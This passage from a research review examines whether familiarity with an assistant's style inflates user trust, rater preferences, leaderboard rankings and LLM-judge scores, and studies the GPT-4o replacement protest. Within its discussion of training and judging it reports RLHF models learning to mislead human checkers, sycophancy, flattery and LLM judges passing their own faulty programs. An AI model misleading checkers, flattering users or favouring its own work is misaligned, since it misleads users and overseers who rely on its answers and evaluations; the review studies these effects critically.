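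People who used the more flattering version were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was uncertain (*p* < 0.10). By comparison, talking to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o made people 5.6 points more likely to want the same one again. The more flattering version also gave fewer counterarguments, so the missing information may have put people off more than the tone did.

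This is only indirect evidence about wariness. Flattery is one part of an assistant's style, and the experiment measured choices and preferences, not whether people doubted what the chatbot told them. A user who tires of compliments can still believe the chatbot's false claims, such as a wrong notice period that the user then copies into a letter.

The experiment can be compared with Liu and colleagues' quiz because both had ten rounds. The ordinary chatbot's influence on decisions did not fade over the session. It narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, a difference that could be due to chance. This chatbot was not meant to mislead anyone, whereas Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time. This is another reason to think that Claude lost influence mainly because of its errors.

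### Frequent users who think better of AI

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested whether the speed at which AI text appears on a screen affects what people think of it. The 297 participants imagined they were writing stories or business documents and watched an AI tool add a passage. People who used AI writing tools daily found the passages more comfortable to read than less frequent users did. Daily and weekly users also rated the AI as more trustworthy than people who used such tools monthly or less often, if at all.

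Zhou and colleagues suggest that daily users are more accustomed to reading generated text, as the fluency account would predict. But the comparison was exploratory, and frequency of use explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is. As in other surveys of frequent users, the higher trust may also have come before the frequent use.

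Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, surveyed 233 students at a Chinese university. Those who often used AI rated its logic somewhat higher than occasional users did (3.69 compared with 3.49 on a six-point scale, *p* = 0.026), and its efficiency clearly higher. Both groups were fairly critical of its style and rated it almost the same (2.89 and 2.86), so frequent use had apparently not changed how much students liked it.

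These were general attitudes. The students also rated two passages, one by a student and one by a Chinese chatbot, but Cun and colleagues did not report whether frequent users gave the chatbot's passage higher marks. Cun and colleagues conclude that students' opinions of AI's logic influenced the ratings, but the published averages seem to contradict this.

An earlier part of the study, which is more informative about recognition, asked 129 students to rate the same two passages and then say which one an AI had probably written. About nine in ten were right, yet about a quarter had given the AI passage the higher mark. Students who preferred it praised its evidence, although the research it cited did not exist. One wrote: "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." The students had to name the AI passage only after rating both, so some may not have thought about authorship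 until then. Even so, some students who could recognise AI prose had preferred it.

### When recognition could lead to doubt

A reader learns something new from recognising an AI's style only if she doesn't already know where the text came from. If a builder sends a letting agent a report on a leaking roof that reads just like her AI assistant's work, she may reasonably wonder whether the builder went up to look. When she asks the assistant about notice periods, she already knows an AI is answering, so recognising its style gives her no extra reason for doubt.

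Zhou and colleagues' participants were in the second situation, because the red text showed them which words came from the AI. Russell and colleagues' readers were closer to the first, but they were looking for signs of AI, while someone using an assistant wants a finished letter. The same person can do both, since the five experts could list the clichés of AI prose in detail and still regularly used language models for their own writing.

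The experts' skill at detection, the weekly users' response to advice and the higher ratings in both surveys all correlate with frequency of use, but these correlations can't settle whether exposure makes people warier. People who grow wary of AI may use it less and then count as occasional users, so frequent users could look contented even if exposure had put many other people off. Liu and colleagues followed the same people over repeated contact with one model, but only for ten questions, and the errors accumulated along with the exposure, so their effects are hard to separate.

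Feedback may explain why only some experience teaches people to recognise AI text. The Czech readers improved only when they learned which passage was the AI's. Russell and colleagues' experts received no feedback during the study, but they had probably received it in their ordinary work, since anyone who asks a model for a draft knows the model wrote it. The letting agent has had hundreds of such lessons in her assistant's style but far fewer in when it is wrong about the law, so she could become an expert at recognising its prose without getting better at catching its mistakes.

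## Does familiarity inflate the ratings that train and rank models?

Developers use raters' choices to train and rank models, so a bias among raters would affect far more people than the letting agent's mistake. Even a slight advantage for familiar answers would move a model well up a leaderboard. It is still unclear whether human raters favour familiar styles, because records of their choices rarely show which styles they already knew. The evidence is better for language models used as judges. Many of them favour text they can easily predict, though this explains only part of their preference for their own answers.

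### From choices to scores

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score, *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, converts the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

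A reward model learns to predict these scores from the text of an answer. When raters prefer A, training raises A's score relative to B's, until the differences in score roughly match the raters' choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that get high scores. A public leaderboard can use the same formula to turn votes across many prompts into a single score for each model. Leaderboards often convert these scores to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

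Suppose that raters respond to an answer's quality, *q*, but also add something for a familiar style, *f*. The formula becomes:

P(A preferred) = σ((q_A − q_B) + (f_A − f_B))

In an invented example, A and B are equally good, but A's style is more familiar, which gives it an advantage of 0.4 in log-odds. Raters then choose A in σ(0.4), or about 60%, of comparisons. On the Elo scale, this is a lead of 0.4 × 400/ln 10, or about 70 points. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the lead came from familiarity or quality, because either could produce the same 60% split.

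The same advantage matters less when one answer is clearly better. If A leads by two points on quality, familiarity raises its share of wins only from 88% to 92%. The advantage also matters less when raters know different styles. If half of the voters on a leaderboard know A's style, a tenth know B's and the rest know neither, A wins about 54% of the votes, and its lead shrinks to 27 Elo points. If both answers come from the same model, as they often do in training, familiarity helps both almost equally. It could then only favour the answer more typical of the model's style.

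Juzek and Ward found a 52.4% preference for AI-favoured words, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 in the formula, or 17 Elo points. Some or all of that preference may come from liking the words at first sight rather than from familiarity.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove an advantage that most raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggesting that raters who work for long periods in distressing conditions may come to prefer different answers. In their version of the formula, an answer's score depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns the average over all the states in the data. The effects of these states largely cancel if they vary at random around a stable preference, but not if many raters stay in the same state for months. With 100,000 ratings, the standard error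 on A's 60% would be under 0.2 percentage points, but the result would still be 60%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan to test it, with five predictions and a pilot study, but they have not yet measured any such shift in raters. Their hypothesis is about stress rather than familiarity, but the same equation would apply if a rater's "state" were the amount of a style the rater had already read.

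### How training could reinforce a familiar style

If raters keep judging a model that learns from their choices, their preference for its style could grow with each round of training. They would score familiar answers slightly higher, and training would make the model write more of them. The raters would then read more of that style and become even more familiar with it.

Developers usually penalise a model during training for straying from its starting point. If training reaches the optimum under this penalty, it multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by e^(d/β), where *d* is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose a model starts by writing half its answers in style A and half in an equally good style B, familiarity raises A's reward by 0.4, and β is also 0.4. One round of training multiplies the odds of style A by *e*,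 or about 2.7, so the model then writes 73% of its answers in that style.

In the second round, raters see mostly style A, and its advantage might grow to 0.6. Training from the new starting point would then raise A's share to 92%. If the advantage had stayed at 0.4, the share would still have reached 88%. A style can therefore come to dominate a model's answers without any feedback loop, because a constant bias accumulates from round to round. This means a developer can't conclude that raters are becoming more attached to a style just because the model's answers are growing more uniform.

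The loop would probably slow down, since each exposure tends to increase liking less than the one before, and raters may eventually tire of the style. New raters would also start without familiarity with it, unless they used the same assistant at home.

There is better evidence that training can raise approval without raising accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but better at convincing people who checked their answers under time limits. People also became more likely to accept wrong answers. The study shows that training can exploit weaknesses in human judgement, but it did not vary how well people knew the models' style, so it does not show that familiarity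 is one of them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed another possible weakness, that people are more likely to believe a statement when the writer presents it confidently as fact.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a mathematical analysis of sycophancy in which Shapira and colleagues found that training moves a model towards agreement if the agreeable answers it already gives tend to earn more reward than its other answers. By the same reasoning, training would move a model towards a style if its answers in that style tended to earn more reward.

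Reward models' preferences can also differ from those of the people whose choices they were trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the two on pairs of answers that differed in features such as length or vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The researchers found signs that these features appeared at different rates in the training answers people had chosen and those they had rejected. They argue that the usual training magnifies such slight patterns. An assistant can therefore end up with a more pronounced style than any of its raters wanted.

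### What is known about human raters

Existing preference datasets can seldom show whether raters favour a style because it is familiar. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that these datasets usually do not record what each rater has seen before, and do not always identify the rater.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing this question in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, for reasons well known in cognitive psychology, and report confirming this in preference datasets. They call this typicality bias and argue that it is a central reason post-trained models give less varied answers.

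If they are right, familiarity already influences the training of assistants. But text can be familiar because it resembles most other writing rather than a particular assistant's. Someone who has never used a chatbot might also prefer an ordinary sentence to an odd one, perhaps because it is clearer. So a preference for typical text doesn't show that raters score an assistant higher because they have used it before.

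Language examiners are a closer parallel, because researchers have compared how examiners with different experience rate the same performance. Carey and Mannell (2009, *The contribution of interlanguage phonology accommodation to inter-examiner variation*) played recordings of three speaking tests to 99 examiners for IELTS, a widely used English test. The candidates were a Chinese, a Korean and an Indian speaker, and the examiners worked in India, Hong Kong, Korea, Australia and New Zealand. After rating each candidate, the examiners reported whether they had had prolonged exposure to the candidate's accent.

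Examiners who knew an accent gave it significantly higher marks for pronunciation, an association Carey and Mannell describe as strong. All the examiners heard the same recordings, so differences in the candidates' performance can't explain it. The researchers chose borderline candidates, whose overall result could depend on whether they got 4 or 6 for pronunciation. The effect may be smaller for candidates who are clearly good or poor, just as familiarity matters less in the Bradley-Terry formula when the difference in quality is large.

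However, the examiners' experience was not randomly assigned, and it was correlated with where they lived. In their later article, *Does a rater's familiarity with a candidate's pronunciation affect the rating*, Carey, Mannell and Dunn report that location mattered separately from familiarity. Many examiners who were not native speakers of English gave higher marks to candidates from their own country. Some of the apparent effect of familiarity could come from this kind of loyalty.

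The higher marks are also partly justified. Good pronunciation is partly a matter of being understood, and examiners who know an accent understand it better. An assistant's prose is easy to read anyway, so raters gain no comparable advantage from knowing it. *Revisiting raters' accent familiarity in speaking tests*, a follow-up with 100 experienced raters, found that the effect of familiarity on how comprehensible speakers seemed also depended on whether raters could see the speaker or only hear the voice. This is another reason not to assume that the effect is the same size for text as for speech.

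### What style-adjusted rankings measure

There is good evidence that style influences votes on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators at LMSYS adjusted the ranking for style by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold type. The ranking changed, and they concluded that style strongly affects how models perform.

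These terms have the same mathematical form as the familiarity term, but they describe the answers rather than the voters. If everyone likes long answers with headings at first sight, the adjustment removes that advantage, even though the advantage has nothing to do with familiarity. But it could leave in place any advantage an assistant gets because voters recognise its usual phrasing. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could identify models from text without formatting, so hiding the models' names and removing the markdown would not necessarily hide their styles.

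Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the adjustment to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. They caution that their analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better, in which case the adjustment would remove some real quality along with the style. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the French government's leaderboard, where a bias towards an answer's style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer. The leaderboard's users may also perceive fast answers as more fluent or reliable, whatever the answers contain.

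A leaderboard could come closer to measuring familiarity by asking voters which assistant they use most. If regular Claude users chose Claude's answers more often than regular ChatGPT users did when comparing the same pairs, familiarity could be the reason. But people also keep using an assistant whose style they liked from the start, so the result would be clear evidence only if the operators had randomly assigned newcomers to one assistant or the other.

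Companies can also adapt their models to the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on Chatbot Arena and published only selected scores, and that makers of proprietary models got more of the site's data than makers of open ones. It argues that access to this data lets companies fit their models to the leaderboard. A model that gained votes this way would have a style that voters already liked, whether or not that style was familiar to them.

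### Measuring familiarity inside a model

Researchers can't directly observe how familiar a text feels to a human rater, but they can calculate how predictable it is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p_i* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then:

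perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable to the model. If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8, the same as if each token were picked from eight equally likely options.

Nik Khah and Bahreini used the logarithm of perplexity to follow changes in two families of small models. Stories from the base version of one family had a perplexity of about 8.2 when scored by a model from the other family. After the first stage of post-training, the figure was about 4.9. A one-word story, "Silence", initially had a perplexity of nearly 500 because the model had no context for predicting how a text would begin. They fixed this by giving the model the writing prompt before the story.

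Reward models seem to score familiar language slightly higher. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to prompts containing "best", "greatest" or "worst". More common English words got higher scores from all ten models for "best" and from seven for "worst". The effect remained after the researchers allowed for positive words being more common. They compare it to the mere-exposure effect, but a common word may also be a more sensible answer than a rare one.

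*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. It measured how much more predictable each answer was to one language model than to language models in general, which removes some of the effect of ordinary wording. This difference accounted for an average of about 1% of the variance in the ranks that reward models gave, and for 4% to 16% with individual models. So a reward model can favour a particular model's style, but on average most of the variation in its scores comes from other sources.

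### Judges that prefer predictable text

Many developers now use a language model, known as an LLM judge, in place of human raters. These judges often prefer their own answers, and in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) asked whether this is because those answers are more predictable to them. They took 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had already compared two models' answers, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs.

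To separate bias from answer quality, the study compared each judge's choices with those of human voters. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer. That difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. In one example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that as a language model it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

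The researchers then calculated perplexity for the six models that allowed it. Four of them favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not one of the two answers was their own. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, did not fit this pattern. In a further test, newer Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them.

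The main gap in this explanation is that the team did not test it on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not calculate that model's perplexity. They also used human votes as the standard, so if human voters favour familiar text too, the comparison shows only how much more the models favour it.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the post-training that makes a model's writing more predictable also teaches it to prefer predictable writing. Each version of their models judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. When asked which story was better, no post-trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

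Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. It also made them unreliable at judging which story was more creative. On that question, one trained judge chose a version of a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. For these small models, poor judgement was a bigger problem than an increasing preference for familiar writing.

### Separating bias from quality

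A judge may give its own answers high marks because they are better. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a bias term to the Bradley-Terry formula, in the same position as the familiarity term. It estimates the quality difference from the combined verdict of three other models and defines a judge's bias as the difference between its verdict and theirs.

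Comparing a model's ratings with those of outside judges can reverse a conclusion about bias. The largest Qwen model preferred its own answers to those of a similarly sized Llama model 52.3% of the time, less often than the three outside judges did (54.5%). Compared only with the Llama model, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, Qwen would have looked biased toward itself. The smallest Qwen model did overrate its own answers, by 41.7 percentage points, while a version 28 times larger overrated its own by 2.1 points.

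Chen and colleagues also tested style directly by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style while keeping their content. This cut the bias of both Llama models tested by more than half, from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the small one and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger one. Rewriting makes an answer both less predictable to the model that wrote it and harder for that model to recognise, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

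The outside judges are an imperfect standard too. On 100 pairs that people also compared, the judges agreed with the human verdict 74% of the time. If assistants share a style that they all favour, all three judges would overrate it, and this method would count their shared preference as quality.

### Recognising one's own work

Programs can be judged more objectively, since a program either passes a test or fails it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether programs by various models would pass particular tests. They then divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and about 2% of the others, a ratio of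 20.

This is partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes, and those were hard to spot. When the researchers compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 for all but the easiest group. On medical conversations, where the standard was the majority view of five models, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100.

The team then tested Wataoka and colleagues' explanation on the nine judges whose perplexity they could calculate. If predictability were the whole cause, self-preference should disappear among texts that a judge found about equally predictable. Among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, self-preference persisted for programs (a ratio of 1.48) and barely persisted for medical answers (1.03), with both ratios reliably above 1. On a third set of tasks, which checked whether answers followed instructions such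 as avoiding commas, the ratio was 0.94, indistinguishable from 1. But a quarter of the texts is a broad group, and a judge's own work may still have been the most predictable part of it.

Self-recognition was more closely related to the bias, at least for programs. When judges identified their own program as theirs, the ratio was 1.88. When they didn't, it was 0.72, so they were stricter with their own work than with other models'. For medical answers, the ratios were 1.01 with recognition and 0.78 without, and for following instructions they were 1.16 and 1.09.

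The researchers did not control which programs the judges recognised, so the apparent preference for a recognised source may have other explanations. A judge might attribute a program to itself because the program looked correct to it. It might also pass its own faulty program because it misunderstands the task in the same way it did when writing the program. Neither explanation involves a preference for a familiar style, and they could account for much of the bias in code, where GPT-5 was also very lenient towards programs by GPT-oss, a closely related model.

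In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language. Most favoured the English answer when the question was in English. Their preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, and a preference for English remained when that difference was held constant. Predictability seems to be one of several influences on these judges.

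### Repeating a claim to a model

Perplexity reflects everything a model learned in training. Researchers can also familiarise a model with a particular claim, much as Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino did with people. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) told four small models to act as social media users and showed each five short news feeds. One statement appeared in every feed. Each model then rated this statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth or, in other runs, for importance, interest or sentiment.

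The extra ratings help to distinguish the two effects of repetition. If repetition only makes statements seem truer, the other ratings should stay the same, but if people generally like familiar things more, all the ratings should rise. The table shows how much higher repeated statements scored than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
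| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret Gemma's results as an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, and Qwen's as a mere exposure effect. Repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but worse on the other measures.

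Gemma's pattern is less distinctive than it looks. In a separate analysis of statements that would have been rated neutral when new, repetition raised Gemma's importance ratings about as much as its truth ratings (0.88 and 0.87 in one setting). The surrounding posts also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in all the ratings, as much as the statements did. The clearest result is that repetition affects models differently, so a finding about one judge may not hold for another.

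### Why a model's familiarity is only an analogy

The fluency account of human judgement depends on people misattributing a feeling of ease, but none of these experiments on models measured a feeling. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. A model judge can favour predictable text without any misattribution, for example because well-written answers were common in its training data and predictability became a rough sign of quality. In the repetition experiment, the earlier posts were still in the model's input when it gave its ratings, whereas people in the human studies had to rely on memory.

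The two kinds of familiarity also have different sources, since a model's perplexity depends on its training data and the letting agent's familiarity comes from a year of conversations with one assistant. An answer in her assistant's usual style could be predictable to that assistant, less so to a competitor's model, and new to a rater who had never used either. If predictable text is easier for people to read, perplexity may roughly indicate which answers raters will find fluent, but it can't show whether a rater's own experience changes the score.

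Bias in LLM judges matters whatever human raters do, because an assistant trained on the verdicts of a judge that favours its own style can learn that style without any person having preferred it. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference in most cases but did not eliminate it, because the judges often made the same errors.

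## What happened when a familiar assistant was replaced?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year, with GPT-5, which wrote in a cooler style. The abrupt change was a natural experiment, an event that researchers can study much as if they had arranged it. Thousands of users protested, and some wrote as if a friend had died. But GPT-5 also had different abilities, and users had no say in the switch, so we can't tell from the protest how much familiarity mattered. Developers also change a model while its voice stays much the same, and users may then rely on a track record that no longer applies.

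### From removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 as the default for all logged-in users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-4o disappeared from most users' menus. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep it. *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the model reappeared for some accounts and then vanished again. On 12 August OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

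Three days later OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and more familiar" because users had found it too reserved. "Familiar" could mean friendlier or more like GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though people on free plans could not choose it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could keep it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

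### What the protesters wrote

Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. One user wrote that switching models was "seriously like meeting a new person."

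Little of the practical dependence seems to have been about work. That category also included feeling valued and understood, and the theme of productivity and automation appeared in only 3.7% of posts.

Lai used a list of phrases, such as "no option" and "forced", to find explicit complaints about lost choice. The list found them in 72 posts, or 5%, but missed most of the complaints that human readers noticed. The published accuracy figures imply that the readers saw an explicit complaint about choice in about 23% of posts, and at least an implicit one, such as a remark that the model had changed without warning, in about 45%. Loss of choice may therefore have been a more common complaint than loss of a companion.

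Claims to rights or a say in decisions appeared in 52% of the posts with the most forceful language about choice, compared with about 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts used such forceful language, and the two word lists overlap in meaning. For example, "removed without consent" counts as lost choice, and "consent" counts as a claim to rights. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so a few people had a large influence on all these figures.

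Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until the end of March 2026. The study covered 61,846 posts in 38 languages and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or the relationship | 37% |
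| Style or quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help or shared history | 11% |

"Trust" here included emotional support and a sense of safety, so the figure is weak evidence of whether people thought GPT-4o was accurate. Of the posts that mentioned style or quality, 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship. People may have trusted GPT-4o partly because of its style, or they may simply have valued both. The sorting is uncertain because only one human researcher has so far checked the reasons in a sample of 200 posts.

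Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, assigned each of 150 posts from 8 and 9 August to one category, with GPT-5 as a second coder. Attachment was the main theme in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared the models' performance. Japanese and English speakers lost the same model at about the same time, so something other than the switch itself must explain the gap between them, such as different habits of writing about feelings online.

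All three studies sampled people who cared enough to post, so none of these percentages describes ChatGPT's users in general.

### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters called the newer models cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each script had ten user messages, and the researchers ran it five times with each of three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. One measure was empathy, defined as recognising and validating the user's feelings.

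Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, but these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). The models differed more clearly in safety. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but worse at avoiding harmful advice (9.28 compared with 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in safety for a loss of empathy.

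That conclusion goes beyond the data, because no users took part. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, rather than the main GPT-5 chat model. The scores came from software made by the first author's company, with no human ratings to check them against. All three averages were near the top of the scale, where a real difference might not show. A reply can also recognise someone's feelings without sounding like GPT-4o. The results cast some doubt on the claim that newer models respond less to feelings, but they can't show that the protesters only missed what they were used to.

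### Judging the models without their names

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, paid for its own blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its 490 evaluators held 850 personal conversations, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. Both models answered each evaluator, under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties.

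Surge AI calls this a clear preference in its conclusion, but a five-point lead could be due to chance. If all 850 conversations were independent, the standard error of the lead would be √((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²)/850), or about 3.3 points. There were more conversations than evaluators, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Some evaluators felt that GPT-4o understood them as a friend would, while others found it gushing. Evaluators marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

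An anonymous developer built a public website where people could choose between unlabelled answers from the two models. The only results are those that users shared on social media, and VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of these users said they preferred GPT-5. The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting, because the models were otherwise too easy to tell apart. This instruction also removed part of the style that people were supposed to be judging.

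Neither test isolates familiarity, because hiding a model's name doesn't hide its style. An evaluator who used ChatGPT every day might have preferred GPT-4o's emojis and encouragement because she was used to them, while someone who had never used it might have liked them immediately. Both preferences would count equally as votes for GPT-4o, and Surge AI doesn't report how much its evaluators had used ChatGPT, so readers can't separate the two.

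The protest was one-sided and the blind results were nearly even, but the protesters and the evaluators were different people. The contrast therefore doesn't show that people wanted GPT-4o only when they could see its name. A fair comparison would ask the same people to judge the same answers with and without the models' names.

To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could show the same unlabelled answers to people who had used GPT-4o for a year and people who joined ChatGPT after the switch, then check whether each group preferred the style it knew. The groups might still differ in other ways, since people who joined later may want different things from ChatGPT.

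### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Losing a familiar voice probably caused some of the distress, but familiarity alone can't have caused it. People had also got used to earlier models, yet Naito describes reactions to the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as complaints about accuracy and cost rather than grief. Naito gives no data for this comparison.

Users may have missed GPT-4o because of its warmth rather than its familiarity. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study found warm chatbots appealing from the first conversation. A user who had liked GPT-4o's warmth from the first day would have missed that warmth when the model was replaced in August 2025, however long she had used it.

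Some users also lost practical help from GPT-4o. One told OpenAI that the model had been a partner in a creative business and that losing it without notice was a huge blow. People who had spent months learning which prompts worked had to start again. They were familiar with how the model sounded and also with what it could do, which had practical value.

Anger at having no choice must also explain part of the protest, given how many posts complained about it. OpenAI introduced four optional personalities for ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived, so users could choose its manner but not the model they wanted. If choice had been the whole complaint, the protest should have faded among paying users once they got GPT-4o back. Wu found that posts continued after August and peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026. These later posts are hard to interpret, because free users never regained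 access and the retirement took the choice away again. Users had two weeks' notice of the retirement, so surprise was not the main problem that time.

By then, most people were using newer models. They may have grown used to the new style, but OpenAI had also made later versions friendlier, and many people probably never change the default model.

A person can miss GPT-4o without having believed its answers more readily than GPT-5's. To find out whether GPT-4o's familiar style had made people more confident in its accuracy, researchers would have needed to know whether users checked more answers in the weeks after the switch. None of the studies of the protest measured this. If checking had increased, researchers would also have had to rule out sensible caution about a new, untested model as the cause.

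### When the voice stays and the model changes

GPT-4o, the model protesters wanted back, had itself changed several times under the same name while they were using it. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list six updates between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the first update, but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed. An update in January 2025 added emojis, and one in March reduced them slightly. In April OpenAI announced "subtle changes" to how the model responded, then reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable.

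GPT-5 switches between models automatically, which made changes of model part of ordinary use. Wu notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could also move a sensitive conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI says ChatGPT will tell users which model is active, but only when they ask. After GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI set old conversations to continue with newer models, so a conversation could contain months of GPT-4o's answers followed by one from its successor.

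The switch to GPT-5 was at least obvious. Users may not notice a smaller update, since even the leading model in Desai and colleagues' tests could not identify the exact versions of recent models from their texts.

A track record is evidence about the model that produced it. If the letting agent has checked ten answers on tenancy law and the developer then changes the model, her checks are evidence about the new model only to the extent that it resembles the old one. The new model could cause her more trouble even if it is more accurate overall.

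Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They used the term "compatibility" for how well an update fits what users have learned from the earlier version. In an invented example, the old model gets 10 of the agent's 100 questions wrong, all of them about local rules. She has learned to look those up, so no errors reach her letters. The updated model gets 8 of those 10 right but 5 of the other 90 wrong, so its total errors fall from 10 to 7. She still checks only the same ten answers, so she catches two errors and sends out the other five.

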